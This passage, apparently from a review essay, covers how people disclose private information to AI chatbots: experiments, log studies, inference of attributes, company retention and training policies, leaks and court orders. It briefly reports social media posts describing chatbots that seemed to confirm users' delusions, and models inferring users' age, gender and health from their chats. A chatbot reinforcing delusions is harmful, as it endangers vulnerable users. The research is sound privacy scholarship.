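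Ten students are too few to estimate how common this is, and they may be more careful with their own documents than with invented ones. But as computer scientists, they should know more than most people about what happens to the text they paste. The result also suggests a problem with surveys that ask people which protective steps they take, because the question brings privacy to mind. An older man who pastes in a hospital letter to have it explained is probably thinking about his illness, and may not notice that the letter includes his address and date of birth.

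### Machines that talk about themselves

One person's disclosure often prompts another's, and early research suggested that a chatbot's disclosure could do the same. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) describes initial evidence that when a chatbot discloses something, users disclose something in return. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites a study in which people disclosed more to a mental health chatbot that disclosed things about itself. Two recent experiments did not find this effect.

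For the bachelor's thesis *Designing Mental Health Chatbots*, Shan (2025) asked 94 people to play a student at risk of expulsion. Each participant's chatbot either disclosed nothing about itself, mentioned facts such as having helped other students, or claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. Participants rated how willing they would be to talk about their fears, feelings, thoughts, habits and relationships. Their average rating on a five-point scale was 2.97 with no disclosure, 3.27 with facts and 3.12 with feelings, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 31 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a modest effect.

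Shan found that people's general willingness to share health information with a chatbot fell by 0.29 points after the emotional version and rose by 0.32 after the version that disclosed nothing. However, participants disclosed no real information. They only gave ratings, and the program filled in stock replies for them.

*From Small Talk to Rapport* (Pineda, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 50 participants said while sorting pipe fittings beside a robot arm that made small talk. Most were from a university, and their average age was 24. With half of them, the robot said little about itself, and with the other half it referred to invented experiences and past conversations with other people. Participants disclosed less to the more forthcoming robot. On the usual reading of the statistical model, this difference applied only to what they volunteered. When the robot asked something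 directly, people disclosed about equally to both versions, and much more than when it didn't ask. As with the chatbots that collected personal information, asking seems to affect disclosure more than manner does.

Some participants doubted that the robot was really sharing anything, since it had no life to share. One objected that the robot would "share what I say to like another worker later on" and stopped talking to it. Petronio's theory of privacy rules would predict this, because people who hear a listener repeat others' conversations can expect it to repeat theirs.

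These results suggest that an AI sharing a few invented confidences in a first conversation won't make people open up, and may put them off. They don't rule out that such disclosure works for an AI companion with a consistent character that someone talks to for months.

### A promise to forget

People sometimes tell strangers things they would keep from friends, because they don't expect to meet the stranger again. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether a chatbot can make people feel similarly comfortable opening up. They randomly assigned 127 American adults to chat with either a "friendly stranger" that said it would forget the conversation or a "friendly companion" that said it would remember. Each person had two short chats a day apart, one about hobbies and the other about loneliness and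 relationships.

When the chat about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. When it came after the chat about hobbies, comfort did not differ significantly, and people enjoyed the companion more. Several said the easy topics had helped them open up. Friendships develop in roughly this way, and the results suggest a product that remembers may feel intrusive at first but gain an advantage as people get used to it.

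People did not differ significantly in how much they wrote to the stranger and the companion, or in how honest they said they had been. They wrote an average of 86 words about loneliness to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a gap that could be due to chance. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* cites a study with a similar pattern, in which people feared judgement less from a chatbot than from a human but reported equally intimate disclosures to both. Feeling more at ease may be a benefit in itself, but it doesn't reliably make people say more.

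The researchers stored every message, including those to the chatbot that had promised to forget, but did not read them. Since storage was the same either way, the promise made people more comfortable. A commercial chatbot could give the same reassurance while its maker kept the conversation.

### Which chatbot adolescents and parents chose

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied warmth with 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each paired with a parent. All read two invented conversations in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a project. In the "relational" version, the chatbot says that it cares and is proud of the student. In the "transparent" version, it is kind but points out that AI has no feelings, and it describes what students generally experience. Participants did not chat with either version, so the experiment measured preference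 and trust but not disclosure.

Among adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot and 13.8% the transparent one, while the rest liked both equally. Among parents, 53.4% preferred the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. These figures exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither. With them included, about 60% of adolescents and 50% of parents chose the relational chatbot.

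Kim and colleagues say in one place that parents picked a chatbot for their child, and in another that all participants picked one for their own lives. If parents were choosing for themselves, the gap is weak evidence of what they would allow for their child.

Adolescents rated the relational chatbot higher on every measure, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent |
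|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Adolescents probably found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful than the other one, so reminding them that it has no feelings may have a drawback. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots equally helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant after adjustments. But that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which was significant.

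Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Their parents also reported poorer family relationships, though parents may not know how supported their child feels. The paper describes the adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot as socially and emotionally vulnerable, but the scores only partly support this. On a scale where 50 is the average for young people, they averaged about 56 for stress and 51 for anxiety. The group that preferred the transparent chatbot, which had only 35 members, averaged about 45 for anxiety, so the difference in anxiety comes mostly from that group's low score.

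The link to disclosure is indirect. In Shan's experiment, people who rated the chatbot higher for trust and comfort were also more willing to disclose (a fairly strong correlation of 0.60). If the same holds for adolescents, a warm style would lead them to say more, and those with the most stress at home would be somewhat more likely to choose that style. Confirming this would require an experiment with live conversations.

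### What people gain by disclosing

Telling a chatbot more makes sense if the answers improve. Callihoo and colleagues tested whether they do when people disclose their sexual orientation or gender identity, using 50 questions that people had sent to counsellors about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and break-ups. They gave ChatGPT each question as written, with a statement that the writer was straight, and with a statement that the writer had an LGBTQ+ identity such as lesbian or transgender. They ran each version three times, producing 450 answers, and counted a behaviour if it appeared in any of the three runs.

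| Behaviour | No identity stated | Straight | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the person's identity | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Dwelt on identity when it was not relevant | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Made discriminatory assumptions | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Left the question partly unanswered | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions. When a question stated an LGBTQ+ identity, the answers mainly acknowledged it, and sometimes made assumptions that nothing in the question supported. A gay man who asked why he could no longer laugh was told that many gay men use humour as a shield against judgement. A lesbian who asked how to help her severely depressed daughter was given comfort for herself and only an offer of practical strategies later. But one answer told a lonely lesbian that nothing about her identity was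 a problem, which someone whose family thinks otherwise might value. The researchers coded the answers themselves and did not ask any LGBTQ+ users for their views.

The test probably understates how much disclosing an identity can help. The researchers added the identity to questions that people had written without it, so it often had no bearing on the problem. Someone asking how to come out to a religious father, or whether hormones could be affecting their mood, can't get useful advice without revealing it. The test also counted a behaviour even if it appeared in only one of three runs, which makes the assumptions look more frequent than a single user would find them.

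In one version of a question that stated no identity, a woman asked whether the voices in her head might be a side effect of medication, and ChatGPT replied as though she had said she was bisexual. Callihoo and colleagues treat this as an assumption by the model. They opened a new chat for each question but kept the default settings, so ChatGPT's memory could have carried the identity over from another test. Someone might also have pasted the answer into the wrong place. If memory was the cause, the same could happen to a person who had mentioned their orientation once, months earlier.

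People may benefit from talking about their mental health less directly. In *Alter egos alter engagement*, people who took another person's perspective wrote more to a wellbeing chatbot, and in greater depth, than those who did not. All participants seemed readier to look after their mental wellbeing afterwards, including those who wrote less. The experiment supports the tactic of the woman who discussed her own problems through a character in a story.

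In the opinion article *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn against treating openness with AI as a sign that stigma has declined. A man who tells a chatbot about his panic attacks because he can't tell his brother has found some relief, but his brother's attitude hasn't changed.

### Older adults and people with a diagnosis

No randomised experiment appears to have measured how a chatbot's manner affects what older adults or people with a diagnosed mental health condition tell it. Claims about these groups are therefore extrapolated from effects found in general samples.

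The closest randomised study of older adults, *The impact of encouraging utterances*, recruited 21 people in Japan for six weeks of weekly conversations with either a human or a robot. It had only four or five people in each group, examined wellbeing instead of disclosure, and excluded people with signs of depression or cognitive decline. *Eliciting a User's Preferences by the Self-Disclosure of Socially Assistive Robots*, which took robots into older people's homes, notes that earlier studies of self-disclosing robots had mostly relied on questionnaires and a few hours in a laboratory. Viranda and colleagues recorded 9,183 conversational turns with their 80 older participants, but all of them used the same assistant, so the trial can't show what they would have disclosed to one with a different manner.

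The evidence on people with mental health diagnoses is just as limited. Shan's participants only imagined being in distress. In Kim and colleagues' study, a third of the adolescents had received a mental health diagnosis at some point, according to their parents. The link between family relationships and preference for the relational chatbot held after accounting for diagnoses, but the study did not measure what those adolescents would disclose.

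The effects could be larger or smaller in these groups. Older Americans in Zou and colleagues' interviews mainly feared thieves and guarded their financial information, so they might quickly notice if a chatbot asked outright for bank details. That habit would do little to protect them from a sympathetic question about their health or their children. Someone who talks to a chatbot at midnight because they can't sleep has more reason to keep talking than a paid participant in a 20-minute study. But paid participants may say more than they otherwise would because they trust the university running the study.

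## What recorded conversations reveal

Logs of real conversations come closer than surveys and experiments to showing what people type to a chatbot on an ordinary day, for their own reasons. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such logs, examined WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. WildChat's creators offered free access to the models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats.

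### Names in translations and code

The researchers drew 5,000 English-language conversations, at most one from each internet address. They used commercial software to search for identifying details such as names and email addresses, and GPT-4 to sort the conversations by task and by sensitive topic. They checked samples of GPT-4's labels by hand and found that nearly nine in ten were right.

WildChat's creators had already tried to remove personal details, but the software still found some in more than 70% of the conversations. The details appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who pastes in an email for translation also shares the names in it, and a programmer may paste in a file with a colleague's name and address at the top.

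The 48% and 16% match the shares of those requests in which the software detected a person's name. The software does not distinguish private individuals from politicians or fictional characters, and it found names in 89% of requests for stories. The 70% figure therefore overstates how often users exposed a real person.

The software also missed potentially harmful disclosures that contained no names, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in milk or an erotic story that could reveal its writer's tastes. GPT-4 classified 6.3% of the conversations as sexual, 4.1% as about healthcare, 3.3% as about personal relationships and 2.0% as about emotions or mental health. Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that people may have chosen WildChat to hide this kind of activity, so the sexual share is probably higher than on other services.

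One user, who could be 12 or 40, wrote that they felt lonely and that their parents were divorcing. WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, records each user's country but not their age, sexual orientation or health, so researchers cannot use it to compare what minors and adults confide, or what gay and straight people confide. Most collections of chatbot logs have the same gap, so they rarely show differences between groups.

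### Chats that people shared by link

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger set of 100,342 conversations. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared them by link, and search engines or web archives had picked them up. The researchers ran a language model on their own computer to detect 44 kinds of private information in what users had typed. It detected some in 8,131 conversations (8%). Location was the most common kind, followed by personal details such as names, family and jobs. Health accounted for only 327 findings, about one for every 300 conversations.

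Three privacy experts checked 200 of the conversations by hand. The model had caught 69 of the 100 that contained private information and wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 that did not. These error rates can't apply to the whole collection, because a model that wrongly flagged 14% of harmless chats would have flagged far more than 8% of all chats. The true share of chats containing private information is therefore uncertain. Mollaeefar and colleagues regard 8% as a minimum for chatbot use in general, because people shared only chats they thought others could see.

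Private information was more common in long conversations. Of the 2% of chats longer than about 15,000 characters, one in five contained some, and 60% of those disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat. People may relax as a conversation goes on, as the participants who talked about hobbies before loneliness seem to have done. But Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that the task may explain the pattern. Someone drafting a complaint, for example, may only need to add their name and address at the end. Longer chats also give people more chances to disclose private information.

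The researchers left out sexual orientation, religion and political views because people seldom state them directly, and judging what a chat implies is subjective. This made the coding more reliable, but it also means the study has no evidence about disclosure of sexual orientation, which is what people who are not out most need to keep private.

### Logs from users of known age

Researchers could work around the missing information by having a model guess each user's age and gender and then comparing the groups. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well a model can make such guesses. They collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also gave their age, gender and country. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the messages.

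For the test, the researchers took 1,057 of these users, all adults, and removed every message in which the users had explicitly described themselves. A language model then guessed personal details about them from the remaining messages. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age.

The model misidentified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella trace the errors to stereotypes, such as assuming that technical questions come from men and that people with contemporary interests are young. A study that sorted users by such guesses would count many older people as young, and might conclude that age makes little difference. People who fit the model's assumptions gain little protection by leaving out their country or gender, while those who don't fit may end up with a false profile.

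In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to search the same volunteers' histories for personal health information. The model detected it in 21.3% of their conversations, many times the share in the other two collections.

| Study | Conversations analysed | How researchers obtained them | What is known about each user | Share about health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
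| Mireshghallah and colleagues | 5,000 | Free chatbot whose users agreed to publication | Country | 4.1% |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 | Links that users had shared | Nothing beyond the text | About 0.3% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 179,057 | Full histories from paid volunteers | Age, gender and country | 21.3% |

Definitions account for part of the gap. Zaman and Hoque counted diet, exercise and sleep habits as well as symptoms and stigmatised conditions, so a request for a running plan could qualify. They rated only 3.6% of the conversations as a high or extreme privacy risk. A full history includes chats that people would not share by link, so it is probably the best guide to ordinary use. However, these volunteers live in countries where many people struggle to see or pay for a doctor, which may lead them to ask a chatbot more often.

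The histories also included the notes that ChatGPT's memory had stored. Zaman and Hoque found that in more than 95% of cases, the message just before a stored note did not ask ChatGPT to remember anything. They also report that the notes tended to describe passing symptoms as lasting traits. A person who once asked about a bad week of sleep, for instance, might be recorded as an insomniac. Zaman and Hoque describe the notes as stored without consent, but their test does not establish this, because some users may have known that memory was on and been happy with it.

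Only nine volunteers were 55 or over, and only one of them was 65 or over, so the data cannot support any conclusion about older adults. The survey did not ask about sexual orientation or diagnoses.

Logs from minors are even scarcer. For *YouthSafe* (2025), researchers helped 15 young people, 11 of them aged 13 to 17, export 344 conversations from services such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. The study aimed to develop a way of detecting risky exchanges, not to measure how much teenagers disclose. As in the national surveys, each teenager needed a parent's consent to take part.

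Another study, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), sorted donated chats with AI companions by topic. Emotional distress was among the topics with the most self-disclosure, with excerpts mentioning trauma, post-traumatic stress disorder and hallucinations. These excerpts suggest that some users had a mental health condition, but a chat alone can't confirm a diagnosis.

### Rebuilding a profile from one conversation

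Researchers can also avoid the problem of unknown users by inventing them. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, they simulated 240 conversations about mental health and measured how much a model could work out about the person in each one. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They drew 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a representative American survey, choosing 80 people each with low, moderate and serious psychological distress. Each profile covered 21 attributes, such as age, occupation, sexual orientation and mental health conditions.
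2. One model, Claude, played the person. Its instructions were to write briefly, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that felt too sensitive. A second model, GPT-5.4, played a supportive chatbot and could not see the profile. The simulated person sent about 12 messages on average.
3. GPT-5.4 then read the finished conversation, again without the profile, and made up to three ranked guesses about each attribute for which it found evidence.
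4. The researchers compared the guesses with the profile.

The model found evidence for about nine of the 21 attributes in an average conversation. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. It therefore recovered about 33% of the profile from a single conversation counting only first guesses, or 41% counting all three. In the most extreme case it recovered 15 attributes, enough to describe a married 43-year-old health practitioner with a child at home, an anxiety disorder and depression. These totals include both attributes the simulated person stated and those the model inferred from hints.

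In 239 of the 240 conversations, the model correctly guessed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes. This figure allows three guesses per attribute, and level of distress has only three possible values, so a model that lists all three is always right about it. Even with one guess, the model was right about the person's mental health conditions in about 92% of conversations. This accuracy is less surprising given that every simulated person had come to talk about feeling unwell, which already reveals a good deal about their mental health.

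The result for sexual orientation is harder to interpret. The model guessed in only 43 conversations, and its first guess was right in 93% of them. Most people in a national survey are straight, so a model that always guessed "straight" might do about as well. Without separate results for gay, lesbian and bisexual profiles, the study can't show whether a chat about low mood is likely to reveal someone's orientation.

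People with serious distress revealed about 41% of the profile, compared with 40% for people with low distress. The researchers conclude that the risk is spread evenly across users, although the consequences may not be. However, they had told Claude to play every person, including the 80 with low distress, as someone going through a difficult period, which may have made the conversations more alike than real ones would be.

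All of these findings are limited because the user was simulated. Claude had the whole profile and wrote what a distressed person might plausibly say, which may be easier for another model to interpret than what a real person types. To check how realistic the conversations were, the researchers had the guessing model read transcripts of real counselling sessions from the HOPE collection. It found evidence for about as many attributes per real session (9.11) as per simulated conversation (9.03), but the attributes were very different.

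| Attribute | Simulated conversations in which the model found evidence | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 98% | 58% |
| Severity of depression | 86% | 27% |
| Age | 47% | 88% |
| Sex | 25% | 86% |
| Education | 28% | 60% |
| Sexual orientation | 18% | 32% |

The simulated people concentrated on their symptoms, whereas real clients mentioned ordinary facts about their lives in passing, such as a husband or a job. The study therefore probably overstates how much a real chat would reveal about mental health and understates how much it would reveal about age, sex and orientation, as the researchers acknowledge. This correction is uncertain because HOPE includes no profiles, so the researchers could not check whether the guesses about real clients were right. In addition, its clients were talking to a counsellor, who may ask more about their lives than a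 chatbot does.

### What parents and teenagers write about companions

Public posts about chatbots describe conversations rather than reproduce them, but the forum often indicates who is writing. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, compared Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions. A language model selected and coded 1,489 posts from two forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents, and the researchers checked samples of its work.

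| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Data collection or privacy as a risk | 1.5% | 3.6% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see from outside the conversation. Parents can notice late-night use without reading the chats, and explicit messages stand out to those who do read them. A chat about a quarrel with a friend looks like any other chat, so parents often miss the emotional support that teenagers describe.

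This explanation is plausible, but the pattern could also reflect why people post. Parents often turn to these forums after a discovery or a crisis, and few would post because their son had vented about a friend. Some parents were also writing about much younger children. The parents' percentages are based on only 139 posts, which Berkane and colleagues found after filtering more than 386,000, so parents rarely discuss the subject there.

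Teenagers and parents seldom mentioned privacy. The few teenagers who did worried about companies training on their disclosures, chats becoming public and the lack of confidentiality in therapy-like conversations. The few parents who did worried about data collection and apps with access to location and browsing history. These concerns come from 23 posts by teenagers and five by parents, so they are examples and not reliable estimates.

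Social privacy, or privacy from people one knows, matters more here than the word "privacy" suggests. Parents described supervising their children's use in 37% of their posts, mostly by reading chat logs, and one knew that her daughter was deleting chats. One young person wrote that sexual role-play with a female character had made them question their orientation. A parent checking that chat log for explicit material might learn about this before their child was ready to discuss it.

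Teenagers in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) gave similar reasons for confiding in Character.AI. Many said the chatbot let them explore sides of themselves they felt unable or unsafe to show offline. Some compared it to a therapist, and one described themselves as a high school student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and borderline personality disorder. Few posts give both an approximate age and a diagnosis, as this one does, though nobody has verified either.

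### Posts sorted by mental health condition

To compare mental health conditions in *LLM Use for Mental Health*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched six social media platforms for English-language posts that mentioned both a chatbot or language model and a mental health term. After a language model extracted the condition, the writer's attitude and the values at stake, about 38,000 posts remained for the main analysis.

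Attitudes differed sharply by condition. On a scale where positive numbers indicate approval, posts about ADHD averaged 0.72, posts about autism 0.56, and posts about depression and anxiety about 0.36. Posts about schizophrenia and related disorders averaged −0.57 and often described chatbots that seemed to confirm delusions. People writing about ADHD mostly valued practical help, while posts about depression were more often about emotional support.

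The results on schizophrenia matter because the interview studies left out almost everyone with a psychotic disorder. But a post that names schizophrenia may come from a person who has it, a worried relative or someone reacting to the news. If people without schizophrenia wrote many of the posts, the negative score would partly reflect their alarm about chatbots and psychosis. People with schizophrenia who found a chatbot helpful may also have written little about it.

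The condition people mentioned was much less closely related to the values they raised, including privacy, than to their attitude. Privacy came up less often in posts about ADHD than the researchers would expect if condition made no difference. People with ADHD may worry less about privacy, or they may not mention it when they describe how a chatbot organises their day.

In favourable posts, privacy tended to appear alongside emotional support, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that people saw chatbots as a private place to confide. They had no clinical records and relied on public posts. People who discuss their condition publicly, even under a username, are probably less afraid of exposure than people who have told only a chatbot.

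## Company policies, leaks, court orders and laws

For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, researchers showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody passes on their conversations. Participants found sharing more acceptable when they had consented in advance, or when the chats were anonymous or free of identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether a hospital or a technology company received the chats, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. Recipient and purpose did matter in the British survey, perhaps because its situations were more specific, such as a credit agency buying a prediction about someone's finances.

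The major chatbot companies generally don't ask for consent before training their models on consumer chats.

### Training, deletion and human readers

King and colleagues found that six American developers trained on chats by default. They relied on policies from May 2025 and a change that Anthropic announced that August. The evidence for Amazon was weaker because its written policies did not mention training, so the researchers used a notice in the chatbot. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the documents and settings of five services in February 2026, but covered only adults' typed chats.

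| Service | Trains on chats by default | What stopping it involves | What can outlast deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Changing a setting, with no loss of chat history | Chats needed for safety or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | Turning off "Keep Activity", which also stops Google saving chats to return to | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |
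| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Changing a setting, which also cuts retention from up to five years to 30 days | Chats flagged by safety software, for up to two years, and their safety scores, for up to seven |
| Grok | Yes | Changing a setting, with no loss of access | Chats needed for safety or legal reasons |
| DeepSeek | Unclear, though its policy allows training | Unclear | Unclear |

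Opting out does less than many users would expect, since it applies only to future training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out but clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply may release the whole conversation for training. Christakis found the same exception at xAI, which makes Grok. Someone who clicks thumbs up on a comforting reply could therefore release a conversation they wanted to keep private.

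Companies also reserve the right to use chats for safety work after users opt out. Anthropic, for example, may use conversations that its safety software flags to improve that software. This probably affects people in crisis more than most users, since messages about suicide are more likely to be flagged. Companies may therefore keep these users' most sensitive chats longest.

All five services in Christakis's study allow staff or contractors to read some conversations. Google gives the plainest warning, telling users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google and Anthropic disconnect chats from the user's account before review. A user normally can't find out whether anyone has read a particular chat. One exception to human access is a WhatsApp mode that Meta launched for its AI in May 2026, which runs on hardware designed to prevent the company from reading the conversation.

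King and colleagues' summary table marks only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping some chats indefinitely, and the paper gives long but fixed limits, such as three years, for Google and Anthropic. Its statement that all six developers keep some chats indefinitely therefore needs qualifying.

### Teenagers' accounts

King and colleagues found that developers differed in how they handled minors' chats. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, but it did not verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 and described no separate approach to teenagers' chats, so the researchers inferred that both probably trained on them by default. That inference is weaker evidence than a stated policy. The paper is inconsistent about whether Amazon accepted teenagers.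 These policies may have changed since.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, still sets a minimum age of 13 and requires a parent's permission below 18. A parent and teenager can link their accounts, which lets the parent manage certain settings and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. The policy does not describe a general right for parents to read the chats, so both parents and teenagers can overestimate what a linked parent can see.

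### Health records and advertising

In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of more than 2,000 American adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information. OpenAI has since built a feature that stores a great deal of it for users who choose to connect their medical records, and has loosened one of the feature's original protections.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* not to train its foundation models on conversations in Health. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated in November 2026, the promise covers only the records that users sync from hospitals, phones and other sources. Conversations that refer to those records may be used for training, depending on the user's settings. If a woman with bipolar disorder syncs her blood tests and asks whether her lithium level is too high, the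 synced result stays out of training, but her question and the reply, which may well repeat the result, can be used.

Health conversations can also create memories that influence later chats. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that users can prevent this with a temporary chat, or keep the memories within a project that has its own memory. Disconnecting a hospital account deletes the synced records within 30 days, but not information from them that already appears in chats. The same applies when a parent turns off Health on a linked teenager's account.

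OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026. According to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear only on the Free and Go plans and not in accounts the company identifies as belonging to people under 18. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but never the chats. Past chats and memory can help determine which ads a person sees if personalisation is on, which Christakis found was the default in the American test.

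OpenAI's *Ad policies* rule out ads in conversations about a sensitive health condition, mental distress, loneliness or unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. A passing mention of one of these topics may not exclude a conversation. If a man asks ChatGPT to plan a week of cheap dinners and adds that his antidepressants have taken away his appetite, an ad for groceries could still appear.

These rules control where ads appear, but they are less clear about whether a sensitive chat can influence an ad shown later beside an ordinary chat. OpenAI lists past chats and memory among the signals it uses for ads and doesn't exclude sensitive chats. The company bans ads for dating apps and sexual health products, which makes it less likely that an ad on a shared screen would out someone. It can also receive purchase data from advertisers, as PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase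 data* reports, so it may know things about users that they never typed.

A company may change its policies while it still holds a person's chats, so someone who checks a policy before confiding in a chatbot can't be sure it will still apply a year later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads "a last resort" in May 2024, and the company announced them 20 months later. Anthropic reversed its default on training with users' chats in 2025.

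### Shared chats in search results

In August 2025, researchers found shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's index that exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Users had created the share links themselves, but someone who sends a chat to one friend may not expect strangers to find it.

The problem extended beyond OpenAI. Mollaeefar and colleagues collected more than 100,000 public chats, including some from Gemini and Copilot. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared chats available to search engines, with the user's name removed. Removing the name would do little to protect a teenager whose chat mentions their school, best friend and sexuality.

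Chats can leak even when no one shares them. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system. Users could have protected their information only by leaving it out of the chats.

### Preserved chats and the New York Times case

A court can order a company to keep chats that users have deleted. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had already removed from their accounts. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule allows exceptions for legal reasons such as this order. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

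Christakis (2026) reports in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that in December 2025, in the same case, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give the opposing lawyers 20 million conversations. The demand later grew to more than 100 million. Almost all of the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

The conversations were "de-identified", meaning that identifying details had been removed. This lowers the risk of identification but does not eliminate it, since Zaman and Garimella's model could often predict a person's country and gender from messages that never stated them. The lawyers wanted evidence about copyright, so they had little reason to look for closeted teenagers or people with depression. The case matters to these groups mainly because it showed that deletion depends on circumstances the user cannot see or control.

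### Chats as evidence

Heppner, a criminal defendant, asked a chatbot for reports on his defence strategy and the charges he expected, which produced about 31 documents. He claimed that legal privilege protected the documents, but Judge Rakoff rejected the claim, according to *Think Before You Chat* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The judge said the question was new nationwide.

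*AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, an article in the Stanford Law Review, disputes part of the Heppner ruling. American courts also protect "work product", meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, and the article argues that this protection covers what the parties prepare themselves, not just what their lawyers write. Another ruling, Warner, conflicts with Heppner on this point, and Christakis regards the question as unsettled.

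Winning that argument would help people who use AI to prepare a case, but it would do little for a mother whose former husband demands her chats in a custody dispute because she once told a chatbot that she could not cope. She was not preparing a case when she wrote that. Christakis notes that litigants can seek an ordinary person's conversations in divorce, employment or business disputes, and that no special privilege protects AI conversations.

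Police access follows different rules. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) argues that prompts and replies are the "contents" of communications under the Stored Communications Act, the US law on access to electronic messages held by companies. The digital rights group EFF maintains that police therefore need a warrant, as they would for other private writing. Christakis describes a possible "reverse-prompt" warrant, which would worry anyone who avoids leaving a record. Police would start with a question, such as one about obtaining hormones, and ask the company to identify everyone who had typed it.

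A warrant requirement does not stop a company from volunteering data to the state. OpenAI's European policy allows the company to share personal data with authorities to protect safety, or if it decides that someone has broken its terms. Christakis found that companies disclose almost nothing about how they choose which conversations to refer to the police, how many they refer or how often they are wrong. Companies could mistakenly refer people who describe violent thoughts they have no wish to act on, but nobody outside the companies can tell how often that happens.

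### What regulators have punished

The clearest American precedents concern mental health services rather than general-purpose chatbots. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million. BetterHelp had promised to keep clients' health information private, then shared data with companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. Because the case was based on a broken promise, it offers less protection against a company that discloses its data sharing in a policy few users read.

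In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, an AI companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Its objections included the lack of a valid legal basis for using the data and the lack of effective age checks. Both objections can apply even when a company has kept its promises to users.

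In September 2025 the FTC demanded information about AI companions from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, without accusing them of wrongdoing. King and colleagues noted that year that the FTC had made three companies delete improperly used data and the algorithms built from it, but had not acted against any large chatbot developer over privacy.

### American health-privacy law

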